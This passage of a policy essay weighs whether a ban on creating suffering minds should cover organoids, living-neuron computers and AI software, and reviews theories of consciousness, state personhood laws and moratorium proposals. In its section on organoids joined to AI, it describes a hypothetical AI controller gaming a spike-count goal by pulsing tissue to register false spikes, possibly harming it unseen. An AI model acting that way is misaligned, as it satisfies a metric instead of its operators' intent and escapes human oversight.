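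Wording the ban to treat neurons and silicon alike still has a drawback, because the ban would have to apply on suspicion, without proof. A threshold of evidence low enough to protect an organoid might also stop companies from building software that feels nothing. So the dispute over whether suffering depends on material matters to how much evidence the law should require, even if it shouldn't determine whom the law protects.

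### Biological naturalism

Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on the brain's living material as well as its workings. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued for this view in a 2025 paper and in "The Mythology of Conscious AI", an essay that won the 2025 Berggruen prize, as Gardels reports in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (2026).

Seth argues that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware. The same program can run on many computers, but a neuron's firing changes the neuron itself, chemicals seep through the tissue to cells with no direct connection, and some firing may help to clear away waste. A chip that did everything a neuron does would need something like a metabolism. If so, Chalmers's surgeons could never replace even the first neuron with a chip. Seth also points out that only the order of the steps matters in a computation, so a computer could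 pause for a million years between two steps, while a brain can't stop and start like that. He thinks experiences such as mood and pain come from the brain's regulation of the body, which extends down to the chemistry that keeps each cell alive.

These points show that a perfect silicon copy would be very hard to make, but they don't show that the details an imperfect copy leaves out matter. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) notes that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. Seth's side can answer that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, so the question is whether pain is more like a storm or more like chess, and nobody has a test that would settle it.

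The philosopher Ned Block makes a narrower claim in a 2025 paper, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* summarises. He distinguishes the computational roles that processes play in the brain from the "subcomputational" biological mechanisms that fill them. For example, one neuron making another more likely to fire is a role, and a chemical crossing the gap between them is a mechanism. Block argues that most theories neglect the possibility that the mechanisms are necessary for consciousness. One could object that the mechanisms are themselves smaller computations, but he replies that anyone who keeps looking at lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't a computation.

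Block has doubted functionalism since 1978, when he imagined the whole population of China using radios to imitate the neurons of one brain for an hour. If functionalism is right, the nation as a whole might feel pain, which seems absurd. Functionalists reply that a brain made of cells doesn't seem like something that could feel pain either.

Biological naturalism doesn't always favour organoids. No theory disqualifies an organoid for its material, but some of the views that exclude chips also exclude organoids because they don't have to look after themselves. In *From chemistry to cognition*, Stibel (2026) argues that consciousness arises when an organism has to settle competing demands that affect its own survival. An organoid has no such demands, because an incubator keeps it alive. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2021) reports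 that Todd Feinberg insists consciousness needs life, while his co-author would accept an extremely advanced machine if it could combine several senses, move, find its own sustenance and survive in nature. An organoid would meet Feinberg's requirement but not his co-author's.

Seth takes an intermediate position he calls substrate flexibility. On this view, more than one material could support consciousness, but not just any material. That would leave open whether a future chip with some of the properties of living tissue could be conscious.

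Both camps have substantial support. Eric Schwitzgebel's draft book *AI and Consciousness* lists Seth, Block, Peter Godfrey-Smith and John Searle among the prominent theorists who think AI consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all. But in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade was 25 to 30%, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Schwitzgebel gives the median for 2100 as 70%. AI researchers aren't experts on consciousness, so the survey is better evidence that the question is open than for any particular answer.

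### Why integrated information theory favours neurons

Integrated information theory doesn't require life, and *Anesthesia for non-traditional consciousness* (2023) uses it as an example of an account that does without biology. But its advocates reach much the same conclusion as Seth about ordinary computers. The theory looks at the physical causes and effects among a system's parts. In simplified form, the amount of integrated information is

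Φ = the minimum, over all cuts, of D(whole system, system after the cut)

A cut removes the influence of one group of parts on another in one direction, and D measures how much that changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future. If signals pass only from group A to group B, cutting B's influence on A changes nothing, so D is zero for that cut and Φ is zero for the system. Neurons usually form loops, however, and if A and B influence each other, any cut between them makes a difference, so Φ is above zero.

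*A Traditional Scientific Perspective* reads the theory as excluding strictly one-way networks but allowing consciousness in computer networks with loops. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and Christof Koch took a stricter view in 2015, writing that even a computer faithfully simulating a human brain would experience next to nothing, because Φ is a property of the physical chip, not the program. Each transistor in a conventional chip interacts with only a few others, whatever software is running. But a chip with physical connections like a brain's could have a high Φ, so the theory favours neurons over conventional computers but not over all silicon.

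On this view, an engineer who moved a program from a conventional chip to a brain-like one just to reduce the electricity bill could create a mind, even though the program behaved identically on both. The ban concerns suffering, but Φ measures consciousness in general, so a high value wouldn't show that any of the experience was bad.

### Material without organisation, organisation without material

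An organoid is made of living neurons, the right material for suffering, but has little organisation. A language model is highly organised and can track a long conversation, plan, and describe itself, which cultured neurons cannot do. But it may be made of the wrong material, and it has no pain pathway and no body to protect.

One can separate the two doubts like this:

P(suffers) = P(the material can support feeling) × P(the organisation is sufficient, if the material can)

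Human neurons can almost certainly support feeling, so the only doubt is whether they are organised in a way that produces it. For a language model, both the material and the organisation are in doubt. If there is a 50% chance that silicon can support feeling, and a 1% chance that the model's organisation is sufficient if it can, then the chance that the model suffers is 0.5%. These numbers are made up, but they show that serious doubt about silicon only halves the risk. Exempting silicon altogether would require near-certainty that it can't support feeling, and neither Seth's nor Block's arguments justify that.

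A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any. It learned to write from human text, which is full of people describing pain, so it would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Companies can also train a model to claim feelings or to deny them. In 2024 Geoff Keeling and colleagues ran a test closer to the hermit-crab experiments, giving several models a game in which the highest-scoring option came with a penalty that the instructions described as pain. Some models gave up points once the described pain became severe enough. But the pain existed only as words in the instructions, and human text also contains many examples of people avoiding severe pain.

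The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing a system that has never encountered human writing about consciousness. If it came up with the idea of inner experience on its own, that would be much better evidence that it is conscious. But companies train models on enormous amounts of text, and removing every trace of feeling from it would be very hard.

An organoid has the opposite problem because it gives no testimony. Researchers can read every number in an AI model, but electrodes pick up only a sample of an organoid's activity. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on emotion-like representations inside its model, which its researchers say drive the model's behaviour. According to The Regulatory Review, they cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

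### Three wordings and six cases

In the table, "covered" means that the wording would apply if the thing turned out to be able to suffer.

| Case | Main doubt about suffering | Any material | Living tissue only | Silicon only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoid | Little organisation, no body or midbrain | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Pain-pathway assembloid | No circuits for unpleasantness | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
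| CL1 culture | Very simple network | Covered | Neurons covered, chip and software not | Chip and software covered, neurons not |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Simple workings, disputed material | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Language model | Disputed material, unreliable testimony | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Organoid connected to an AI model | May be one system or two | Covered | Unclear if a mind spans both | Unclear if a mind spans both |

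The cortical organoid and the pain-pathway assembloid are easy to classify, since both consist entirely of cells. A ban that covered only silicon would let a laboratory add circuits for unpleasantness to the assembloid and then apply capsaicin to it. There seems to be little reason to want such a rule, though a critic of AI might support it without having thought about organoids.

The CL1 is harder to classify because it contains both materials. In *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues define systems of this type as deliberate combinations of biological and silicon parts. Any feeling in a CL1 would presumably be in the neurons, because its chip mainly delivers pulses and records spikes. A ban covering only living tissue would therefore be enough for the current machine, while a ban covering only silicon could apply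 to the chip and miss the neurons, the only part that could plausibly suffer.

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error from numbers that its designers call rewards. Some of the numbers may be negative, which looks like punishment. In a task with no end point, such an agent tries to maximise

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Adding a constant c to every reward raises G by c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so its best course of action stays the same. A programmer could turn every punishment into a reward this way, and the ideal behaviour would not change. So a minus sign in the code is no evidence of suffering. If anything in such an agent felt bad, it would more likely be an outcome that was worse than the agent had predicted, a quantity that many of these programs also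 calculate.

In the experiment by Cortical Labs and Honda, cultured neurons and DQN, one of these algorithms, both learned to steer through the same simulated grid. A ban on living tissue could apply to the neurons but never to DQN. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the two solve the task in different ways, and functionalists and biological naturalists could both treat them differently. The shared task doesn't show that they are equally likely to feel.

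The ban's wording matters most in practice for language models, because so many people use them and they are so easy to copy. Growing the pain-pathway assembloid took more than three months. Liebman points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that if sentient AI is possible, a programmer could create billions of sentient AI systems with a few keystrokes. According to The Regulatory Review, no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But if that changed, a ban limited to living tissue would leave out by far the largest group of beings that might suffer.

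### An organoid connected to an AI model

*Integrating neural organoids and AI* (Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of combining the two. An AI model can help plan an experiment, suggest a drug to try on the tissue, or analyse recordings from it. It can also control the electrical pulses and drugs that the tissue receives, either in an open loop, where it follows a user or a database, or in a closed loop, where it reacts to the organoid. A model that only gives advice or analyses data does not make the organoid more likely to feel, but one that controls the stimulation could change how the tissue develops.

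Harris and colleagues warn that people may credit the organoid with what the AI has learned, which could also happen with the neurons in the Doom demonstration. They knew of no demonstration of organoid learning that lasted more than a few minutes. They recommend trying the same AI model with different organoids and the same organoid with different models, and checking the tissue under a microscope for structural changes. Until somebody runs such tests, skilled behaviour by a combined system is weak evidence of what the tissue itself can do.

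Their example of how a closed loop could go wrong is also relevant to the word "deliberately". An AI model whose goal was to increase the number of spikes could learn to pulse the organoid repeatedly, because each pulse can be recorded as a false spike, as it could in DishBrain. Harris and colleagues suggest that stimulation by an AI could also cause abnormal wiring or spontaneous seizures. If the organoid could suffer, the AI might hurt it for weeks with a pattern of pulses that no person had chosen or seen. The laboratory might be liable under a recklessness standard for leaving the loop unsupervised, but nobody would be liable under a standard based on aims.

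Whether the combination could be a single mind depends on the theory. For a functionalist, a mind could span both parts if they exchanged enough information, as the two halves of a brain do. Biological naturalists would consider only the tissue. Integrated information theory counts only the grouping of parts with the highest Φ, so an organoid joined to a chip by a few dozen electrodes would probably remain a separate system, because its cells interact much more with one another than with the chip.

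A ban that covered only living tissue would leave a gap if software did something the organoid needed in order to feel, such as keeping it awake. A company could then argue that the suffering mind was partly software and therefore exempt. Extending the wording to "any mind that includes living tissue" would close this gap but make the restriction to tissue look arbitrary.

Harris and colleagues would prefer regulators to focus on risks other than artificial consciousness. They classify each risk of these combined systems as observed, plausible or possible. They list biased data and cell-line contamination as observed but artificial consciousness as only possible, meaning that people have speculated about it without evidence for or against. They also note that scientists have long experimented on pieces of brain taken from animals and human patients. These pieces can be larger than an organoid,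 with mature structure and perhaps traces of memory, but people generally regard them as non-conscious.

This comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who worries about organoids but has never thought about surgical samples. It doesn't show that either is safe, because nobody has a test for consciousness in a brain slice or an organoid. The ban would also treat the two differently, because a surgeon who removes tissue to treat epilepsy isn't trying to create anything, whereas a laboratory grows an organoid from scratch. Harris and colleagues call concern about current organoids premature at best, but they also find the usual arguments against organoid consciousness "too simplistic".

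### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Some American states have started to write laws about the moral and legal status of machines. Their definitions, or lack of them, show how easily a rule about AI can cover or miss living neurons by accident.

| State | Status | What it denies | Definition of AI | Does it cover a CL1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Personhood | None | Unclear |
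| Utah | Law since 2024 | Legal personhood | None | Probably, under one category or another |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Being a "person" in state law | None, but a list that includes any type of machine | Probably the device, less clearly the cells |
| Ohio | Bill, in committee in April 2026 | Sentience and personhood | Broad | Probably |

Idaho's one-paragraph statute, *Personhood Status* (Idaho Code, 2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" and defines none of them. A culture of human neurons isn't a nonhuman animal, and a court might not regard living cells as an inanimate object. Whether the culture is artificial intelligence depends on whether "artificial" describes how it was made or what it is made of. Liebman reports that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with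 rights, trees that own themselves and robot brothels, examples that don't help a court classify a dish of human cells.

The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) has a longer list, barring courts, the legislature and other public bodies from recognising legal personhood in eleven categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The last category is "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Domains are the broadest groups in biology, and one of them contains all animals, plants and fungi. The statute defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, so a bare organoid would fall into the last category unless it were a member of our species, in which case the statute would arguably make it a human being. No court is likely to accept that reading, but the text doesn't rule it out. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho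 and Utah have also adopted laws declaring embryos people. The usual argument for those laws doesn't extend to an organoid, because it can't grow into a person.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, called Utah's law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

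Tennessee's new law excludes AI, algorithms, software and "any type of machine" from the state's definition of a person, according to FastDemocracy's page on *HB 849* (2025). The original draft, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), would also have defined "life" by capacities such as growth and reproduction, and excluded machines from that definition. A CL1 would have been hard to classify under that draft, because it is a machine containing living cells. The official summary of the enacted version mentions only the definition of a person.

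Ohio's House Bill 469 goes furthest, because it would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes. Its definition of AI, quoted in Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), covers software, machines or systems that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving, and that produce outputs by algorithms, rules "or other computational methods". A court would probably find that the CL1 fits this definition, because it is a machine, its makers claim that its neurons learn, and software turns the spikes into moves by a rule. An organoid alone in an incubator would not fit, because it produces no output by computation.

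If this bill became law, connecting an organoid to a computer would make it legally nonsentient, even though a closed loop is one of the things that make sentience more plausible. Probably nobody intended this. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, distinguishes between humans, made in the image of God, and "synthetic intelligence", according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). A network of human neurons that a company grew to order doesn't fit neatly into either category. The industry group TechNet calls the bill's definition too broad, according to The Highland County Press's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, though it presumably has ordinary software in mind.

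Fewer states have such laws than some accounts suggest. The Regulatory Review and SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* both include North Dakota, but Liebman says its legislature removed the prohibition from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. By June its sponsor, Cody Maynard, was talking about reviving some of his ideas in new versions, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), which suggests that the bill had failed. Maynard told SAN that he wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their AI. That is a sensible aim, and a legislature can achieve it without deciding what a machine feels.

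These laws need not prevent a ban on creating suffering minds. States protect dogs from cruelty without treating them as persons, and they could do the same for organoids or software. But under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so a ban that gave an organoid a right not to suffer could make it a person, which Utah's law forbids. A ban that only imposed a duty on laboratories would be safer. Under the rival "bundle" theory, personhood is a cluster of rights and duties, and a single protection would probably not create it.

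### Whether a one-sided ban would move the work

No state has banned the creation of suffering minds in only one material, so there is no direct evidence on whether work would move to the other. The European Union's rules on cosmetics are a partial comparison. The EU banned animal testing of cosmetic ingredients in 2009 and the sale of cosmetics tested on animals in 2013. Companies could switch to testing for skin irritation on reconstructed human skin, which laboratories had already developed, but there is still no complete substitute for animal tests of the effects of long-term exposure. This suggests that work would move to the other material where that material can do the job.

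Under a ban on sentient living tissue, computing could switch to silicon, but medical research could not. Ordinary software can do anything a CL1 does in a game better and more cheaply, so a company that had to give up its neurons would lose little. But a laboratory studying Timothy syndrome can't replace a patient's cells with a chip, because a simulation includes only what researchers already know about the disease. Some of that work might move to animals if the ban exempted them. If it didn't, the work would stop or move to another country.

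A silicon-only ban would hardly push AI companies towards neurons for now, because a living culture can't run a language model. The more realistic risk is that a company could attach a few living cells to a large silicon system and claim that the ban didn't cover the hybrid. The Doom demonstration suggests that the cells might not have to do much. A legislature could deal with this by covering any system with a silicon part, but then the ban would again apply to nearly every organoid on an electrode array.

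The people most likely to switch between living neurons and silicon are those who want to create a feeling system, for example to study how consciousness arises. They are few, but the ban is most clearly aimed at them, and many of them don't mind which material they use. If the law covered only one material, they could use the other.

Neutral wording formally removes that option, but its effect would depend on how inspectors applied it. Birch's brainstem rule gives them something to look for in tissue, but software has no agreed equivalent. If a laboratory had to submit recordings of its organoids while a software company only had to assert that its program felt nothing, work would tend to move to the material that nobody inspected. A neutral ban therefore needs a separate test for silicon. A rough test could check whether the system has to keep itself going and settle competing demands,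 as Stibel suggests, since an inspector could at least examine that. Functionalists would also want to check other features, such as whether outcomes that the system treats as bad affect everything else it does.

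## A permanent ban, a moratorium or a limit open to review

The word "ever" makes the ban sound more final than a law can be. A legislature can repeal almost any statute, and even a treaty that uses the word "never" may allow withdrawal. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise "never in any circumstances" to develop such weapons, yet a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The dispute over "ever" is therefore largely about whether the people who want to grow the tissue should have to get a permanent ban changed, or the people who want to stop them should have to get a moratorium renewed before it expires.

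### The case for acting early

A rule is easiest to pass before anyone depends on what it forbids. Cortical Labs has about 40 customers and roughly 140 machines in data centres. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* reports that FinalSpark incubates thousands of processing units. But no large business yet depends on cultured neurons for its income.

Embryo research shows how an early limit can work. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a ban on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made the limit law in 1990. No laboratory could then keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days, so the limit restricted almost no research. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and researchers soon began asking for more time. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed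 growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, but the British law did not change. Parliament would have found it much harder to introduce the same limit in 2016.

Delay is riskier with living neurons because they are easy to multiply. One stem-cell line can supply any number of cultures, and at Cortical Labs' rack price of $20,000 a unit, 1,000 machines would cost $20 million. A company could go from a few cultures to thousands before a government held its first hearing, and every buyer would have a reason to oppose a rule.

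### The "brain farming" posts

A campaigner writing as Novel Minds Project has made this case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The writer defines "brain farming" as the commercialisation of new forms of consciousness for computing, and accepts that today's living-neuron computers probably have no moral value.

*Brain farming* calls for a global ban on commercialising biological computing systems. Work could continue in "carefully regulated research contexts", but commercial, military and consumer uses would be illegal. The writer is highly confident that somebody should act now but much less certain that this ban is the right action. In March 2026, after the data-centre company DayOne announced its plans for living-neuron computers, the writer called for a more immediate measure, a moratorium on using living neural tissue as commercial computing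 infrastructure.

The main argument for acting early is a comparison with factory farming, where campaigners have a lot of public sympathy but still struggle against businesses that are already rich and practices that already seem normal. The concern is that living-neuron computing could become just as established. Cortical Labs' chief executive hopes the company will become like Nvidia, supplying hardware on which others build. The comparison is a good guide to the politics but a weaker guide to the harm, because hardly anyone doubts that a pig can suffer, while it is uncertain whether neural organoids can.

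*Brain farming* also answers the objection that the campaign distracts from digital minds, which could be far more numerous. The writer replies that digital consciousness may be impossible, and that if it is possible, laws and institutions built for neurons could serve as a model. Another objection is that living computers might be safer than advanced AI. The writer thinks AI is moving too fast for that to matter, and that regulated research could yield the same knowledge without sales.

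The last objection is that nobody could enforce a global ban. The writer points to international coordination on human experimentation and on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Both are weak precedents for a ban and fit a licence better. The rules on human experimentation mostly require consent and review. The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function work in 2014, then replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and there is no worldwide ban on such research.

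Few people replied, and they disagreed about the premise. One thought a Pong-playing culture very unlikely to be more sentient than a modern language model, and another thought the culture vastly more likely to be. A third answered that most voters can picture living tissue suffering more easily than software, so campaigners should start with living tissue. *Let's not farm human brains*, a short post in support, makes a similar point about public feeling, citing the comments under Cortical Labs' video. Its author is unsure what action would look like.

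The demand would limit how many suffering minds a market could produce, but the ban is meant to prevent even one. A university could still create such a mind as long as it did not sell it. It is also unclear whether Cortical Labs could keep selling machines to the university, or whether a drug company could test medicines on one of them.

### Metzinger's moratorium to 2050

Thomas Metzinger's proposal is broader because it covers research as well as sales. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create conscious experience in a built system (synthetic phenomenology), or knowingly risks doing so.

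Thomas Metzinger argues that nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines could increase it dramatically and irreversibly, since people could make a great many of them. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware, so he calls the risk "incalculable" and thinks it unethical to take an incalculable risk of that size. He pairs the ban with a duty to fund research into the question. Governments could lift the ban before 2050 or extend it, depending on the findings.

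Metzinger explicitly does not call for a permanent ban. In an interview, Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he said that people might agree to drop the moratorium as early as 2030. His earlier principle, in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (2013), was that we should not create or risk artificial suffering "unless we have good reasons to do so". The ban examined here is stricter than either because it has no exception and no end date, but it is also narrower. It covers only minds that suffer and people who create them deliberately, whereas the moratorium covers consciousness of any kind and includes people who knowingly risk creating it.

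He also gives two reasons to expect resistance if the rule comes late. The first is that a company might profit from suffering, which could make a machine learn faster because the machine couldn't switch off that motivation. The worry applies to neurons too, since DishBrain's cultures improved significantly only when random pulses followed a miss. The second reason comes from his time on the European Commission's expert group on AI, from 2018 to 2020. By Metzinger's account, the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw discussion of long-term risks as bad for marketing. This is one member's recollection, but if it is right, the AI industry was already too strong in 2019 for an early rule on software, whereas the living-neuron industry is still small enough for one.

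Whether the moratorium covers living neurons depends on what "post-biotic" means. The 2021 text forbids work that risks consciousness on "post-biotic carrier systems", and its examples are robots and AI. One footnote describes synthetic phenomenology as designing conscious systems "on artificial hardware", which would leave out a dish of neurons. But in 2013 Metzinger explained that he chose the word "postbiotic" for systems that are neither purely natural nor purely artificial, and one of his examples was artificial control structures running on a "fully biological substrate". That describes a CL1 quite well. An organoid alone in an incubator fits less clearly, because it runs no software.

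Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, names organoid intelligence as a possible source of consciousness and classes such systems as postbiotic. The moratorium therefore probably covers living-neuron computers and advanced organoids, if we read "postbiotic" as Metzinger now uses it. A court would have only the 2021 text and could rule either way.

If the moratorium covers organoids, it could cover many of them. The 2025 article endorses the view of the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that people may ignore a risk only if its probability is much lower than 0.1%. None of the expert bodies has said that the chance of a sentient organoid is that low, and "very unlikely" would not meet that threshold. Researchers who had read the expert bodies' reports and kept growing pain assembloids might then be "knowingly" taking a risk, and would have to stop until 2050.

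Metzinger's own theory of suffering is much kinder to organoids than his moratorium. He lists four conditions, all of them necessary:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a state as its own.
- Some of its states represent something as bad, and they enter that model.
- It can't recognise the model as a model, so it can't distance itself from what the model contains.

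Cortical tissue with no body probably doesn't meet the second condition, so on this theory it could be conscious but unable to suffer. Metzinger still applies the moratorium to consciousness, because the conditions are only a first attempt and nobody can yet check them. He also suggests a narrower limit, that nobody should intentionally create even a rudimentary artificial self. That limit would allow far more organoid research, but nobody knows how to detect a rudimentary self in tissue.

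*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the 2021 argument as unsound in its present form, saying that it rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. If the error is attributing human-like suffering to a kind of thing that cannot have it, the objection is much stronger for software than for human neurons, which can certainly take part in suffering when they belong to a person.

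### How much depends on one guess

Arguments about a "suffering explosion" depend on numbers, so it helps to try some. The probabilities below are assumptions for illustration, not estimates.

Suppose that 1,000 devices run for ten years, about as many as Singapore may eventually house. Each holds one culture at a time, and the operator replaces it every six months, which is as long as a CL1 keeps cells alive. That makes

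1,000 devices × 2 cultures a year × 10 years = 20,000 cultures.

If each culture has a probability p of suffering, the expected number that suffer is 20,000 × p.

| Assumed p | Expected number of suffering cultures in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00002 |

The first row describes something a government should stop unless the benefits are very large, and the last describes something nobody needs to think about. The devices are the same in every row, and no experiment has yet shown which row is correct. Growth in the industry matters much less. The industry would have to grow from 1,000 devices to 10 million to raise the result as much as changing the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred.

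The cultures are much alike, so they probably all suffer or none do. That makes a review more valuable, because a discovery about one culture would apply to all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they all suffer, and a government allows the devices but reviews them after two years, when operators will have used 4,000 of an eventual 20,000 cultures. Without a review, the expected number of suffering cultures is 200. If the review is sure to detect suffering, and the government then bans the devices, the expected number falls to 40. If the review has an even chance of detecting it, the expected number is 1% of 12,000 (the first 4,000 plus half of the remaining 16,000), or 120. If no test works, the number stays at 200.

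A review can only be as reliable as its test for suffering, and no reliable test currently exists. This uncertainty is a reason to stop now where little would be lost by stopping. Where much would be lost, it is a strong reason to fund research on a test.

### The case against permanence

Stopping research would hurt patients who need new treatments. The families who sent advocates to Asilomar live with conditions such as Rett syndrome, severe autism, Alzheimer's disease and traumatic brain injury, for which few effective treatments exist. According to Stanford's report, the advocates did not want research to slow down, but they wanted oversight strong enough to prevent an ethical failure that could derail it. They worried that clinics might sell unproven "organoid therapies" to desperate families, as some have done with stem cells, and that overly strict rules might delay real treatments.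 These concerns support a well-designed limit, but they are hard to reconcile with one that nobody can adjust when a treatment is at stake.

Researchers would also do much of the work on animals instead. British laboratories carried out about 2.7 million procedures on living animals in 2023, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that the British government hopes organoids will help to replace some of them. A ban might spare some animals, because transplanting organoids into animals could increase demand for them, a concern the Council also reports. But for research that can be done entirely in a dish, a ban would probably cause more suffering in mice than it would prevent in tissue, as Ishida and colleagues fear.

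These objections apply fully only to a ban with a low threshold, since present tissue probably can't suffer. But a university's lawyers, unsure whether a ban covers a new assembloid, might refuse to approve any borderline work. A broad phrase such as "neural tissue capable of experience" could therefore end work on retinas and spinal cords that no expert worries about.

Early thresholds also go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. When Germany first allowed work on imported embryonic stem-cell lines in 2002, it admitted only lines that existed before January of that year. The permitted lines aged, better ones appeared abroad, and in 2008 parliament moved the date to May 2007. The cutoff was meant to ensure that German demand did not lead anyone to destroy an embryo, and parliament kept that aim when it moved the date. A permanent law that fixed the date as well as the aim would have prevented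 this change.

A fixed threshold can also protect too little. If lawmakers made a working brainstem the permanent test, and researchers later found that cortical tissue could suffer without one, companies could still cite the law as proof that their work was allowed. This is probably the best reason for cautious people to want thresholds that can change, though those who support permanence out of caution tend to overlook it.

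Raising the alarm early also carries a political risk. Metzinger told the Sentience Institute that people might stop listening if nothing happened for ten years, but he did not think this was a rational reason to stay quiet, since progress can be slow for decades and then suddenly accelerate. He is right, but a rule that depends on public support has to keep that support through the slow decades.

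### Four designs

| Design | Treatment of a new kind of tissue | How the rule changes | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Forbids it if it meets a definition fixed at the start | Only through a new law | Stops harmless work, or misses harmful work, for as long as the law stands |
| Time-limited moratorium | Forbids it until a set date | Ends or continues on that date | Blocks the research that would settle the question, then expires without an answer |
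| Licence triggered by listed signs | Allows it, but requires permission once a sign appears | A regulator updates the list | Permits suffering that shows no listed sign, or that officials think worthwhile |
| Permanent principle with revisable thresholds | Allows it up to the current threshold and forbids it beyond | A review body moves the threshold | Lets the threshold go out of date, or lets interested parties loosen it |

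An absolute ban is the easiest to explain and the hardest to negotiate away. It suits acts that don't need a very careful definition, such as cloning a human baby, which Britain banned in 2001. Creating a suffering mind is different, because people may do it without knowing.

A moratorium works well when researchers can expect to learn something during it. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, scientists at the Asilomar meeting replaced the pause with safety precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The pause lasted less than a year because biologists could test whether an altered microbe survived outside the laboratory. We have no similar test for suffering, and no particular reason to think one will exist by 2050. Metzinger's added phrase, "until we know what we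 are doing", is a better end point than 2050, though it could turn a moratorium into a permanent ban.

A licensing system handles uncertainty better than a permanent ban or a moratorium. Birch's brainstem rule and the Nuffield Council's list of factors could supply the signs of possible sentience, and an inspector could ask for less harmful methods instead of only approving or refusing a project. But a licensing body exists to grant licences, and one modelled on Britain's animal-research law would presumably allow some suffering in organoids too, which anyone who accepts the moral claim behind the ban would have to regard as a defeat.

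The last design keeps the moral claim fixed but allows the measurements to change. The Biological Weapons Convention works roughly this way. Its central promise has not changed since 1972, but its members meet about every five years and have agreed that it covers techniques developed after they signed. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Enforcing a permanent principle about organoids would require records that British laboratories do not yet keep.

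Gradual loosening is the more likely problem in a small field where most of the experts also grow the tissue. As a safeguard, a regulator could be allowed to tighten a threshold on reasonable suspicion, but to loosen one only with published evidence and the agreement of people with no stake in the work. The reviews would also need fixed dates and money, because a threshold that is never revised is as rigid as a permanent one. According to Stanford, a participant at Asilomar in 2025 observed that after a burst of reports on editing the genes of human embryos, few organisations gave the subject continuing attention.

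With those safeguards, the fourth design seems the best of the four because its mistakes would be the easiest to correct. If the brainstem rule turned out to be too lax, the regulator could lower the threshold without reopening the question of whether creating suffering minds is acceptable. An absolute ban would force lawmakers to reconsider the threshold and the principle together, giving opponents of the principle a chance to remove it.

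### Different limits for computing and medicine

The same principle should apply to cultures owned by hospitals and by data centres, because ownership makes no difference to any pain a culture feels. But where nobody knows whether the tissue feels anything, what would be lost by stopping harmless work also matters. Computing would lose much less than medicine, because it can switch to silicon.

Kagan argues that living computers could cut carbon emissions. In Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?* he says there is "a compelling environmental reason" to explore them, even if they take over only a small share of processing. Without a benchmark to support it, this argument justifies research but does not yet justify accepting a moral risk. Some participants at Asilomar doubted that biocomputing served any compelling need.

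Computing should therefore have a lower threshold for stopping than medical research. A medical laboratory would go to review at the first listed sign and stop only at a working brainstem, while a company using the same tissue for computing would have to stop at the first sign. Flat cultures like those in the CL1 show none of the biological signs, so they could continue, provided that connection to a game counted only as a reason for monitoring. If it counted as a sign, the rule would stop every living-neuron computer at once, which the evidence doesn't justify.

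A company could easily get around a rule that treats medicine and computing differently by calling its computing medicine. Cortical Labs sells the same machine for both, and a company could describe almost any task as a model of disease. Regulators would have to judge the use by what customers actually run on the neurons.
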